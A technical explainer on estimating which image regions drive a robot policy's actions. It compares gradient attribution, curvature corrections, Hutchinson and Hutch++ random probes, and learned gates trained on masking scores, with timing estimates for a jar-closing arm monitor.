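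**Saturation** occurs when the network is on a flat part of a curve. Suppose an attention weight follows the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the lid is so clearly visible that $z = 6$. The weight is then 0.998, and a slight blur hardly changes it. Hiding the lid completely lowers $z$ by 8 and the weight by 0.88, but the drop estimated from the derivative is only 0.02. The lid would get a low score because its strong signal puts the weight on the flat part of the curve.

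**Cancellation** can occur within a single region when the region affects the output along two paths. Suppose one path contributes 1.00 and the other -0.90, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second path by 10%, to -0.99, the estimate is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. In the example with the lid and its shadow, by contrast, the effects of two regions cancelled and each region's estimate was correct.

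Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the derivative only for the rest of the network. This takes less computing than two extra forward passes. To reduce cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the derivatives that flow through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. The language model in $\pi_{0.5}$ has 18 layers, so by the estimate above the 18 backward passes would take 1.4 to 2.8 seconds and miss both of the arm's next deadlines.

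### Adding curvature

The straight-line estimate can be improved by adding a term for curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the exact effect of changing a component's output $a$ by $d$ as

$$M(a + d) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d + \Phi(d).$$

$M$ is the model's output score, $\nabla M$ is its gradient, $H$ is the Hessian (the table of second derivatives), and $\Phi$ is the remainder. Software can compute the product $Hd$ by differentiating the gradient, without building $H$. On a model with 410 million parameters, this took 2.8 times as long as computing the gradient.

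If the change is large, the engineer can divide it into smaller steps and recalculate the gradient and the curvature at each one. With $K$ steps, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient only | One curvature step | Five curvature steps |
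|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, identifying a person in a sentence | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia 410M, identifying a person in a sentence | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction worked well in the first two cases and did little for recalling facts. In Pythia, a single step more than doubled the error, because the change was too large to approximate from the curvature at the starting point. Blurring a grid cell may well be too large a change too.

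Most of the error came from the layers after the changed component. A correction that used only the curvature at that component made the estimate worse, with errors above 750%. This is discouraging for camera pixels, since every layer of the policy comes after them.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate. In Pythia, they flagged components with a score above 0.3. This caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

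Neither the correction nor the reliability score saves a robot any time over blurring a region and rerunning the policy, which takes one forward pass and leaves no approximation error. Because each region has its own $d_i$, the correction needs a separate curvature calculation for each one, and that calculation takes longer than a forward pass. The score contains the same curvature term, so checking a region takes as much computation as correcting it.

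### Checking the gradient with a few masks

A cheaper remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tried this on language models with up to 32 billion parameters. In their main experiment, each tested layer of Gemma 2 9B had up to 14,336 neurons, and they measured 256 of them:

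1. They computed the gradient estimate for every neuron and sorted the neurons into eight groups by the size of the estimate.
2. They measured the exact effect of a small sample drawn evenly from the groups.
3. They added the median error of the sample to all the estimates they had not checked.
4. They spent the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

On three tasks, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. It took 1.25 to 2.08 seconds per layer. The correction had to come from the even sample, because calculating it from the neurons with the largest estimates almost doubled the error on two of the three tasks.

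Reusing the errors measured on earlier prompts to correct estimates on new ones cut the error in each component's estimated average effect by 75 to 79% when the task was recalling facts. But it raised the error by 52% in one of the two models when the task was identifying a person in a sentence. An engineer transferring corrections from old robot episodes to new ones would therefore have to test them separately for each task.

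The jar-closing arm has no time for a representative sample, but its monitor could blur each of the cells with the largest gradient estimates to measure its true effect. If one backward pass takes 79 to 158 ms, the 290 ms before the next plan leave time for two to four masked runs at 51.8 ms each, and the 510 ms for stopping the task leave time for six to eight. Very small batches are less efficient, so fewer runs may fit.

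This would catch cells with a large derivative but little real influence, such as a patch of wall, but it would miss a saturated lid because the lid would never make the shortlist. The monitor could always include the lid and the gripper in the masked runs, since they are known to matter for the task.

### Gradient maps of robot policies

Evidence on robot policies themselves is thinner. BYOVLA's comparison with GradCAM, which missed most of the objects that influenced Octo, is a warning that a single backward pass can fail on a real robot. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, applied a simpler gradient method to $\pi_{0.5}$. They averaged the commands in a chunk into one vector $u$ and differentiated

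$$s = u \cdot \frac{u_0}{\lVert u_0 \rVert},$$

where $u_0$ is the same vector held constant. The gradient shows which pixels would strengthen or weaken the average movement in its current direction. They then calculated what share of the gradient fell on the object that the task was about.

This score takes only one backward pass to compute, but it omits some information a monitor needs. A reflection that pushes the arm sideways has no effect on $s$ if the average movement is straight ahead. Averaging also hides a change that moves the early commands to the left and the later ones equally far to the right.

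Zhao and colleagues used the score to evaluate STAR, a method that carries information about the target object into the policy's last layers. STAR raised the gradient's share on the object in all five groups of test tasks, while attention maps hardly changed. A masking test agreed with the gradient result. When the object was covered with the picture's average colour, the last layer of the action generator changed by 8.7% with STAR, compared with 5.6% without it.

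But a larger share of the gradient on the object did not reliably make the robot more successful. $\pi_{0.5}$ improved in only two of the five groups, and most of the gain came from one of them, where the success rate rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. In the other three, the success rate fell by 0.2 to 2 percentage points. An alarm based on this share would need its own test against actual failures.

### Sudden changes such as closing the gripper

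Gradients are least reliable when a small change in the input can switch the action. For the jar-closing arm, the clearest case is the command to open or close the gripper. Suppose this command follows the same S-shaped curve as the attention weight, and hiding the lid again lowers $z$ by 8. If the policy is undecided, at $z = 0$, the derivative predicts a drop of 2, but the command can only vary between 0 and 1, and the true drop is 0.5. This estimate is four times too large, while the derivative's estimate at $z = 6$ is about 45 times too small. The lid's score could therefore jump from one plan to the next even though the policy depends on the lid in both.

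Chen and colleagues measured a related sensitivity, the largest singular value of the Jacobian of the action with respect to the starting noise. This is the greatest factor by which the action generator scales a small change in the noise. In a small policy they trained on LIBERO, this factor stayed below 1 for most of an episode. It rose above 1 shortly before the gripper opened or closed and fell again right afterwards.

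They then looked at 32 moments of high sensitivity around gripper movements. In 81% of them, the most sensitive command lay within two steps of the recorded switch. Shifting the noise slightly in the most sensitive direction made the gripper switch up to two commands earlier or later. Because they selected these moments for high sensitivity, the 81% does not measure how often sensitivity rises without any gripper movement.

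The experiment varied the noise and not the picture, so it does not prove that sensitivity to the lid peaks at the same moments. That seems likely, though, because near a switching point anything that shifts the decision has a large effect. The noise measurement also takes less computing than an image gradient, because the noise enters the network only at the action generator, so the backward pass can stop there.

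A monitor can detect a planned gripper switch directly from the chunk, without extra computation. For those plans, it should do a masked run that hides the lid instead of relying on the gradient. The chunk does not show when the policy nearly switched the gripper, such as when the gripper hovers over the lid and stays open. High sensitivity to the noise could reveal such cases, which also need a masked run.

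## Estimating sensitivity with random probes

One backward pass scores every region of the picture, but only for one weighted combination of action values. If no particular combination matters, the engineer can choose the weights at random and square the results. Zhang and colleagues propose this as future work on ISS and suggest it could reduce the attribution to "one to two backward passes". That is fast enough for the jar-closing arm, but the scores must also be accurate enough to use.

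### Hutchinson's estimator

The idea comes from numerical mathematics, where researchers often need the trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Some matrices are too large to write out, although a computer can still multiply them by a vector. The Hutchinson estimator uses a vector $z$ whose entries are random signs, each +1 or -1 with equal probability. For a matrix $A$,

$$z^\top A z = \sum_a A_{aa} z_a^2 + \sum_{a \neq b} A_{ab}\, z_a z_b .$$

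Since $z_a^2$ is always 1, the first sum is the trace of $A$. In the second sum, each product $z_a z_b$ is equally likely to be +1 or -1, so it averages to zero. The expected value of $z^\top A z$ is therefore the trace of $A$, which makes the estimate unbiased.

For attribution, the relevant matrix is $g_i g_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the predicted change in the 128 action values when region $i$ is blurred. Its trace is $\lVert g_i \rVert^2$, the region's squared sensitivity, and $z^\top g_i g_i^\top z$ is simply $(z \cdot g_i)^2$. A monitor can estimate it as follows:

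1. Draw a random sign for each action value and add up the signed values to get $z \cdot a$.
2. Run one backward pass from this sum, which gives $z \cdot g_i$ for every region.
3. Square the results, and average them over several probes, each with new random signs.

The same pass can estimate the interaction between regions, which ISS includes. If $G_i$ is the sum of the other regions' vectors, the average of $(z \cdot g_i)(z \cdot G_i)$ is $g_i \cdot G_i$. On average, random probes therefore reproduce the first-order version of ISS, including its straight-line error.

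### An example with three regions

Suppose the action consists of only three values, the gripper's planned shift in millimetres sideways, forwards and upwards. Blurring the lid changes them by (2, 2, 1), blurring the jar's rim by (1, 1, 1) and blurring a reflection by (2, -1, 0). Reversing all the signs in a probe leaves the squares unchanged, so only four different probes are possible:

| Signs | Lid | Rim | Reflection | Total |
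|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 25 | 9 | 1 | 35 |
| + + − | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| + − + | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| + − − | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Average | 9 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

The averages match the true squared sensitivities, but a monitor with time for only one probe gets one of the four rows at random. Half the time, the reflection appears nine times as important as the lid. None of the rows puts the lid, reflection and rim in the correct order. With two independent probes, the reflection still scores higher than the lid a quarter of the time and ties with it another quarter.

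### How large the error is

The error of one probe comes entirely from the products of different signs:

$$(z \cdot g)^2 - \lVert g \rVert^2 = 2 \sum_{a<b} g_a g_b\, z_a z_b .$$

These products are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so

$$\text{Var}\left[(z \cdot g)^2\right] = 4 \sum_{a<b} g_a^2 g_b^2 = 2\left(\lVert g \rVert^4 - \sum_a g_a^4\right).$$

For the lid, this is $2 \times (81 - 33) = 96$, which is also the variance of the lid's four scores in the table. Averaging $R$ independent probes divides the variance by $R$, as *Dynamic Trace Estimation* (2021) states for matrices in general. The standard deviation is therefore at most $\sqrt{2/R}$ times the true score. The times below assume the backward passes run one after another.

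| Probes | Largest relative error | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 79–158 ms |
| 2 | 100% | 158–316 ms |
| 8 | 50% | 0.6–1.3 s |
| 16 | 35% | 1.3–2.5 s |
| 200 | 10% | 16–32 s |

The last row makes no sense for this arm, because 128 backward passes give the full Jacobian with no sampling error. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), a survey, recommends the plain estimator only for rough estimates, since each additional correct digit requires about a hundred times as much computation.

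The error can be smaller than the bound. If a region affects only one action value, such as the gripper command, a single probe gives the exact score. But the possible error grows quickly as the region affects more values. For $d$ action values, *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) bounds the relative variance of one probe by $2(1 - 1/d)$. With eight values, this allows a standard deviation of up to 132% of the true score.

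Random signs are a good choice of probe. Weights drawn from a bell curve, as in an algorithm in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), also give an unbiased estimate, but its variance is $2\lVert g \rVert^4$, without the term that is subtracted for random signs. Probing one randomly chosen value at a time can make the variance far larger, according to the survey.

There is some evidence from training that one probe might be enough. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida trained a small classifier of handwritten digits to be less sensitive to changes in its input. It made almost no difference whether they computed the size of the Jacobian exactly or estimated it from one or three random probes. But training repeats the estimate over many steps and images, so much of the noise averages out. A monitor explaining the arm's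 current plan has only one set of pictures, so it can't rely on this averaging.

### Rankings need more probes than totals

Suppose the lid's squared sensitivity is four times that of a patch of wall. If both affect many action values in unrelated directions, an estimate from one probe ranks the wall above the lid about 30% of the time. This falls to 20% with two probes and 3% with eight.

The problem gets worse with many wall patches, because any of them can score high by chance. With 35 patches, at least one scores higher than the lid 63% of the time when two probes are used, and about 22% of the time with eight. One or two passes are therefore not enough to identify the region that drove the action.

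They may be enough for a total over many regions. Adding up the squared sensitivities gives the trace of $A = \sum_i g_i g_i^\top$, and the relative error of $R$ probes is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{Rk}}, \qquad k = \frac{(\text{tr} A)^2}{\lVert A \rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert A \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all the squared entries of $A$. The number $k$ describes how many directions the sensitivity is spread over. It is 1 if every region pushes the action along the same line, and 50 if the sensitivity is spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions. With $k = 50$, one probe estimates the total to within 20% and two to within 14%.

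The 128 action values of the jar-closing arm probably don't provide that many directions, because a smooth movement changes neighbouring commands in similar ways. If each region shifted all 16 commands in a chunk by the same amount, there would be at most eight directions. If the sensitivity were spread evenly over those eight, the error would be about 48% for one probe and 34% for two. Estimates this rough might reveal that the policy has become several times more sensitive to its pictures, but not a moderate change.

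This difference between rankings and totals matters for the Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) because it depends on the top-ranked regions. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also use an unranked version that divides the total score of the irrelevant areas by that of the whole picture.

Noise affects NMR@10 much more than the summed version in the example with one lid cell and 35 wall cells. If the lid has a score of 4 and each wall cell has a score of 1, the lid alone holds just over 10% of the total, so the true NMR@10 is 0. With two probes, the estimate is 0.5 or more at least 63% of the time. The summed version has a true value of 0.90 and a typical error of only about 0.08, because the errors of the wall cells largely cancel.

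Summing helps less when there are few regions. In the three-region example, the reflection accounts for 29% of the total, but the estimate from a single probe is 3%, 9% or 82%. An engineer who switches to the summed version would also have to test it against failures, since the reported correlation with task success applies to the ranked version.

### An exact score for the next action

The engineer can also avoid random error by measuring sensitivity for the next command alone instead of the whole chunk. That command has eight values, so eight backward passes, one per value, give its exact derivatives. Squaring and adding them gives each region's squared sensitivity. Eight random probes of the whole chunk take the same time but can have errors of up to 50%.

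The exact score leaves out the seven other commands that the arm executes before its next plan. A reflection that pulls the arm sideways only in the last few of them therefore gets a low score. Eight passes also take too long to help change the next plan or stop the task. But time hardly matters in an incident investigation, so there is little reason to accept random error there when only eight values are of interest.

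A monitor can get a rough answer early and an exact one later if it chooses the sign patterns together instead of drawing each independently. The four probes in the three-region example averaged to the exact scores because their signs balanced out for every pair of values. Eight such patterns exist for eight action values, and the table of their signs is called a Hadamard matrix. If time runs out after four passes, the monitor has an estimate that uses all eight values, whereas separate passes for the first four values would give no information about the other four.

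### A study with 8 and 16 probes

Researchers have used random probes to study robot policies offline. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (October 2026) examines world action models, which predict future video along with the robot's actions. It mainly studies how best to give such a model additional visual features from another image encoder, but it also measures how strongly the model's actions depend on those features.

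The analysis covers nine moments, one from each of the approach, grasp and placement stages of three LIBERO episodes. The action chunk has 32 commands of seven values each, grouped into 96 values for translation, 96 for rotation and 32 for the gripper. The separate groups keep changes in the gripper command from mixing with changes in position. The features come from two camera images, each divided into a 7 by 7 grid.

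For each group $g$ with $d_g$ action values, the study uses random signs divided by $\sqrt{d_g}$ and runs the backward pass through all ten refinement rounds, holding the noise fixed. The score for cell $p$ of camera $c$ is

$$\hat{s}_{g,c,p} = \left[\frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \left\lVert \frac{\partial (z_r^\top a_g)}{\partial F_{c,p}} \right\rVert^2 \right]^{1/2},$$

where $F_{c,p}$ contains the added features in that cell. Eight of the nine moments use 8 probes per group and the other uses 16. With 8 probes, this takes 24 backward passes per moment, compared with 224 for the full Jacobian. The study then averages the scores over all 98 cells.

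The study compares four ways of supplying the features. Attaching them to the model's existing image representation as additional channels worked best, with an average success rate of 81.5% on a robustness benchmark, 5.1 percentage points above the next-best method. The translation and rotation components of these models' actions were also more sensitive to the added features. According to the study, this suggests that the models make more use of the new information.

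Eight probes are a reasonable choice for this comparison. The error can reach 50% for a squared score, but taking the square root roughly halves it, and averaging over the cells may reduce it further. The gain from averaging is limited because the cells share the same random signs, so their errors may be correlated. Taking the root also makes the estimates about 3% too low on average, though this should affect all four methods about equally.

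Using the probes to identify which cell mattered most would be much less reliable, and the study does not do this. It measures only how strongly the action responds to a small change in the features, so a high score doesn't show whether the response is useful. Nine moments is also a small sample for linking sensitivity to success.

### Divergence in flow-based policies

Policies that turn noise into actions by flow matching have another use for Hutchinson's estimator. Training methods sometimes need to know how likely a policy is to produce a particular action. This depends on whether the action generator draws nearby noise samples together or pushes them apart, a property called divergence. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction of correction and $x_\tau$ the partly refined action, then

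$$\log p(x_1) = \log p(x_0) - \int_0^1 \text{tr}\left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{v}}{\partial x_\tau}\right) d\tau .$$

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* that FFJORD, an earlier flow model, estimates this trace with random vectors instead of computing the full matrix. In *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints*, Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) use an unbiased estimate of the divergence to train control policies that keep trying varied actions.

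This trace uses the derivatives of actions with respect to partly refined actions, not with respect to images. It can indicate how narrowly the policy has settled on one movement, but it can't show whether the lid or a reflection led the policy to that movement.

### Whether Hutch++ helps

Mathematicians have found ways to get a more accurate trace from the same number of matrix products. The best-known is Hutch++, which works in three stages:

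1. Multiply the matrix by a few random vectors to find the directions in which it is largest.
2. Calculate the part of the trace in those directions exactly.
3. Estimate the rest with ordinary random probes.

*Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2020) showed that the number of products then grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ for a relative error $\varepsilon$, instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. This holds for matrices without negative eigenvalues, which include all the sensitivity matrices here. Under the survey's version of the guarantee, 52 products are enough for a 10% error, compared with up to 200 plain probes.

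Hutch++ cannot run with only one or two probes because its stages need at least three matrix-vector products. Liu and colleagues bound the relative variance at $2/m$ for $m$ plain probes and $18/(m(m-3))$ for Hutch++ with $m$ products. The bounds are equal at 12 products, where both correspond to a relative standard deviation of 41%, and with fewer products the plain estimator has the smaller bound. Actual errors may be smaller than either bound, so even with fewer than 12 products Hutch++ could still be more accurate on some matrices.

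The products in the first stage also take longer than plain probes. A plain probe needs only $z \cdot g_i$, which takes one backward pass, while finding the largest directions requires the full vector $Az$, which takes a backward pass followed by a forward-mode pass. The two stages cannot run in one batch because the second cannot start until the first has finished.

*Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) presents two later versions. One decides during the calculation how many products to use for each part, and the other, Nyström++, can do all its products in one batch. *XTrace* (2023) splits its products into two equal batches and uses every random vector both to find large directions and to estimate the rest. These methods make better use of dozens of products, but two products are still too few for a reliable ranking.

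Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a robot might do better to reuse the largest directions for several steps. When they added Hutch++ to FFJORD and recalculated these directions at every step, training took about ten times as long. Reusing them for ten steps saved much of that time without noticeably harming the results.

An engineer could take this further and calculate the main directions offline, from logged episodes. If two perpendicular directions $q_1$ and $q_2$ accounted for 90% of the total squared sensitivity, two backward passes would give

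$$\lVert g_i \rVert^2 \approx (q_1 \cdot g_i)^2 + (q_2 \cdot g_i)^2$$

for every region, with no random error and 10% of the total missing. The passes would take an estimated 158 to 316 ms, so they might finish in time to change the next plan. This depends on $\pi_{0.5}$ having so few important directions, which an engineer would have to check on the arm's own logs. A new reflection could also push the arm in a direction that rarely appears in those logs, and its score would then be too low. A third, random probe in the remaining directions could sometimes catch this, but it would take another backward pass.

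## Training a small network to predict the slow score

The remaining shortcut that Zhang and colleagues suggest for ISS is to do all the masking offline, then use the resulting scores to train a small network, called a learned gate, to predict the scores from one ordinary run of the policy. Researchers call this approach amortization because one large computation in advance allows many later predictions that each take little compute.

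Zhang and colleagues make this proposal in part of a sentence in a list of future work. They propose using "learned gating mechanisms" to produce a deterministic online score from a single inference. They don't specify what the gate takes as input, how to train it, how much data it needs or whether it also controls which parts of the picture reach the policy.

### A gate for the jar-closing arm

A gate can reuse numbers that the policy computes anyway. Inside the language model of $\pi_{0.5}$, each of the 768 image tokens holds 2,048 numbers that already reflect the instruction, unlike the image encoder's output. One possible design is:

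1. **Input:** for each of the 49 cells in each camera's picture, the average of the tokens that the cell covers, taken from one of the later layers of the language model.
2. **Output:** one score per cell, or 147 in total, from a network with a single hidden layer of 256 units.
3. **Targets:** centred ISS scores for the same cells, computed offline.
4. **Loss:** the squared difference between prediction and target, summed over the cells.

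This network has about half a million weights and needs roughly 150 million operations per plan. A desktop graphics card can perform those in about a microsecond, so most of the delay comes from starting the computation, and the total should stay well under a millisecond. The gate can finish before the action generator. On this arm, it would easily meet the 40 ms limit for vetoing a command, whereas ISS takes more than 100 times that long.

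The gate is fast, but its inputs do not include the random numbers that the action generator starts from, so it can only predict what the policy uses in a scene on average over that noise. Its map is also only a prediction of what masking would show, because no region is hidden. Repeating the calculation exposes random error in ISS but cannot expose the gate's errors, because a deterministic gate gives the same map every time, even when that map is wrong.

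### Scoring the picture or filtering it

In machine learning, a gate usually does more than score. It decides which information passes. Du, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-ACL*, built one of this kind to make robot policies faster. A five-layer network scores the 256 patches in each camera's picture, and only the best 32 or 64 go on to the language model. The policy's own weights stay fixed. The loss is

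$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert_1 + 0.5\,\lVert \tilde a - a_{\text{gt}} \rVert_1,$$

where $\tilde a$ is the action for the reduced picture, $a$ the action for the full picture and $a_{\text{gt}}$ the action in the human demonstration. Choosing the top patches is an all-or-nothing step with no useful derivative, so during training a softer version fades the low-scoring patches towards the encoding of a black picture. Training takes a few hours on one processor.

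Keeping 64 patches per camera cut the running time of OpenVLA-OFT's language model from 63.5 ms to 46.8 ms, and the average success rate on LIBERO was 97.0% instead of 96.8%. With 32 patches, success on the long tasks fell from 94.2% to 88.7%. For $\pi_{0.5}$, keeping 64 patches lowered the average by 0.8 percentage points to 96.1%.

Du and colleagues suggest that the patches the filter keeps show what contributes most to the action, but these patches are a doubtful guide for a monitor. The filter keeps 64 patches from every camera, even one that shows nothing relevant. It scores the patches before they are combined with the instruction. It also looks for a set of patches sufficient to reproduce the action, so it may leave out a second view of the lid that also influences the policy.

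Filtering also changes the policy, so an engineer would have to repeat the safety tests, and ISS scores measured on the original policy would no longer describe the robot's behaviour. A gate used for diagnosis should therefore only score. Its mistakes then don't change how the arm moves unless the monitor responds to the score.

### Many rough labels or a few precise ones

Labelling 10,000 states with 100 masks each takes 14.4 hours on one processor, at 5.18 seconds per state. It would be better to take about three states from each of the 3,600 episodes on which Zhang and colleagues trained the policy than to take every plan from 400 ten-second episodes, because neighbouring plans look much alike. The averaged tokens for 10,000 states fill about 6 GB, and a network as small as the gate should train on them in minutes.

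The labels may not need 100 masks. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, show that a predictor can learn from very noisy labels if they are unbiased. For a cell with exact score $S$, noisy label $\hat S$ and prediction $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g - \hat S)^2\right] = (g - S)^2 + \text{Var}(\hat S).$$

The gate does not affect the variance, so the prediction that best fits the noisy labels also best fits the exact scores. In experiments, training on noisy labels gave better accuracy than spending the same computing time on each example separately.

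Unlike random error, bias in the labels is something the gate learns. ISS scores are unbiased, and centring only shrinks them all by the same factor, $1 - 1/N$ on average. Setting negative scores to zero, however, adds a positive bias because the random errors no longer average to zero. The engineer should therefore set negative scores to zero and calculate the Nuisance Mass Ratio only on the gate's output, never on its labels. The original and masked runs also have to start from the same noise, with a new draw for each state.

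Noise does slow training down. For a linear model, the bound that Covert and colleagues derive on the remaining error is proportional to

$$\frac{n/m + c}{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of labelled states, $m$ the number of masks per state, $n$ the variance from a single mask and $c$ a term that does not depend on the noise. Each state costs $m + 1$ runs, including the one on the original picture. For a fixed total number of runs, the bound is therefore lowest at $m = \sqrt{n/c}$. If $n$ is 100 times $c$, the best choice is ten masks, and the 14.4 hours would cover about 91,000 states instead of 10,000. Nobody has measured this ratio for ISS, and a bound for linear models is only a rough guide to a neural network. Covert and colleagues warn that extreme noise can stop training from working, and they leave the best balance open.

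Testing the gate does require precise labels, because its error against noisy labels never falls below their variance. Labelling 200 states with 1,000 masks each would take another 2.9 hours. These states should come from episodes the gate has not trained on. The engineer should also compare the gate with a map that always marks the lid and the gripper, because such a map may fit familiar scenes quite well while being useless for diagnosis.

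### Predictors for photographs and heartbeats

Researchers have tried amortization mainly on classifiers. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to predict Shapley values in one forward pass. An older method, CXPlain, learned from scores computed in advance, but FastSHAP needs no such labels. At each training step, it hides a random part of the input and minimises

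$$\left(v(s) - v(\mathbf{0}) - \sum_{i \in s} \phi_i\right)^2 .$$

Here $v(s)$ is the classifier's output when only the regions in $s$ are visible, and $\phi_i$ is the predicted contribution of region $i$. The contributions of the visible regions must therefore add up to the change in the output.

ISS allows a similar shortcut. If one mask changes the action by $\delta$, the gate can train on

$$\sum_i (1 - m_i)\,(g_i - \delta)^2 .$$

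The best prediction for each cell is then the average change over all masks that hide it, which is by definition its ISS score. Every masked run becomes a training example, so training needs no separate labelling stage.

On the Imagenette photographs, FastSHAP explained 1,000 pictures in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, took 1,090 minutes. Training FastSHAP took 146 minutes, so it saved time overall after about 134 pictures. On CIFAR-10, training took 694 minutes and the break-even point was about 1,530 pictures. When Jethani and colleagues removed the highest-ranked regions, the classifier's accuracy fell faster with FastSHAP's rankings than with those of a KernelSHAP version that hides regions in the same way, although that version was better at picking regions to keep. A predictor can outperform its slow counterpart because it averages out noise over many pictures.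 FastSHAP also remained competitive when trained on a tenth of the Imagenette data, or about 950 pictures.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer, AHA, to predict the order of importance of parts of a picture instead of their scores. Training deletes and restores the parts in the predicted order, and rewards orders that make the classifier's confidence fall quickly during deletion and recover quickly during restoration. For one image classifier, training took about 4.5 hours on four processors. Each heat map then takes 16 ms, against 0.86 to 13.6 seconds for the slower methods in the comparison. Schinagl and colleagues estimate that the time saved makes up for the training time after about 1,200 maps against the slowest of these methods, 14,000 against another and 19,000 against the fastest. These figures count elapsed time. In processor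 time they are four times as high, because training occupies four processors.

For the jar-closing arm, labelling 10,000 states takes as much computing as making 10,000 ISS maps. The arm makes 10,000 plans in 67 minutes of operation, so a gate that used the network to score every plan would soon save as much computing as the labelling took. How soon matters mostly for offline work, since ISS maps arrive too late to use online anyway.

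The loss of accuracy is clearest in *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which explains classifications of signals such as heartbeats by scoring named stretches of the signal. The exact method takes about 12.6 seconds per heartbeat. The paper describes two fast networks under the same name. One learns in the style of FastSHAP from the signal alone. It is about 1,000 times as fast, but its faithfulness on heartbeats is 0.556, compared with 0.828 for the exact method. Faithfulness here is the rank correlation between the scores and the classifier's response when a stretch of signal is replaced.

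The version meant for deployment is 290 to 710 times as fast as the exact method and much more faithful than the other network:

| Data | Exact method | Deployed fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| Heart recordings with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.533 |
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | 0.556 |
| Synthetic signals with extra variables | 0.921 | 0.694 |

With only 20 recordings, the difference in the second row is not statistically significant. This version was trained on the exact method's scores for just 400 to 1,000 signals, which favours precise labels. Its input also includes the results of a quick masking sweep over the classifier, which give it information about the model as well as the signal. Menadjiev and colleagues changed the labels, the inputs and the network together, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. If the information about the model caused it, that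 is a reason to prefer a gate that uses the policy's activations over one that uses only the pictures.

### A predictor trained on a robot policy

No published work seems to have trained a gate on ISS scores or used one to monitor a robot. The closest work is *ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small network, called a gaze head, on the results of masking experiments on a frozen $\pi_{0.5}$. The gaze head predicts how relevant each image patch is from the images, the instruction and the robot's joint state. The paper used delicate real-world tasks, such as plugging in a 24-pin connector with less than 0.4 mm of clearance.

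The labels are very sparse. At each training step, Zhu and colleagues mask each whole camera image once and separately blur two regions in it, each two by two patches. With three cameras, that makes nine altered inputs, compared with 100 for ISS. The head still learned a useful map. On human-annotated frames, 40.3% of its total relevance fell on the parts that mattered for the task, compared with 16.3% for the policy's own attention. When the head trained without the masking results, its map became almost uniform.

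Zhu and colleagues use the head to retrain the policy so that its attention follows the predicted map, which raised the success rate from 77.0% to 91.5% over 200 trials. The work is less encouraging for monitoring, because the comparison with human annotations tests whether the map marks what should matter, while a monitor needs to know what the policy actually relies on. An accurate map of a badly distracted policy would score poorly in that comparison.

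The labels have the same problem. They measure how much a blur increases the policy's error relative to a human demonstration:

$$r(S) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}(\text{blurred picture}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}(\text{original picture}).$$

If a reflection pulls the gripper off course, blurring it brings the action closer to the demonstration, so $r$ is negative and the reflection ranks low. ISS would rank the reflection high because it measures any change in the action. A gate for diagnosis should therefore use the sparse sampling of *ActGaze* with the targets of ISS.

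### Scenes unlike the training data

A gate trained on ordinary episodes is least reliable when something unusual happens, which is also when a monitor is most useful. In measurements by Zhang and colleagues, with their chosen setting, masks changed the action by an average of 0.0010 on tasks from the policy's training and 0.0064 on new ones. A gate that had learned only from the familiar tasks would have to predict scores far outside the range of its labels. It would still produce a tidy map, but if no reflection in its training data had ever affected the action, it might mark the lid as usual while the arm followed a reflection.

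Schinagl and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure. They retrained a classifier with a white circle in every picture of sunglasses, until the circle alone was a reliable cue, and then applied an explainer trained on the original classifier. Its map marked the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. Training the explainer for a few more steps on that picture, using the new classifier, moved the map towards the circle. This is a single demonstration, but it shows that an explainer's maps can still reflect the old model after the model has been retrained.

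That repair would be too slow for the arm. AHA tests 16 deletions and 16 insertions in each training step, and the forward passes for 32 masked pictures alone would take about 1.7 seconds with $\pi_{0.5}$.

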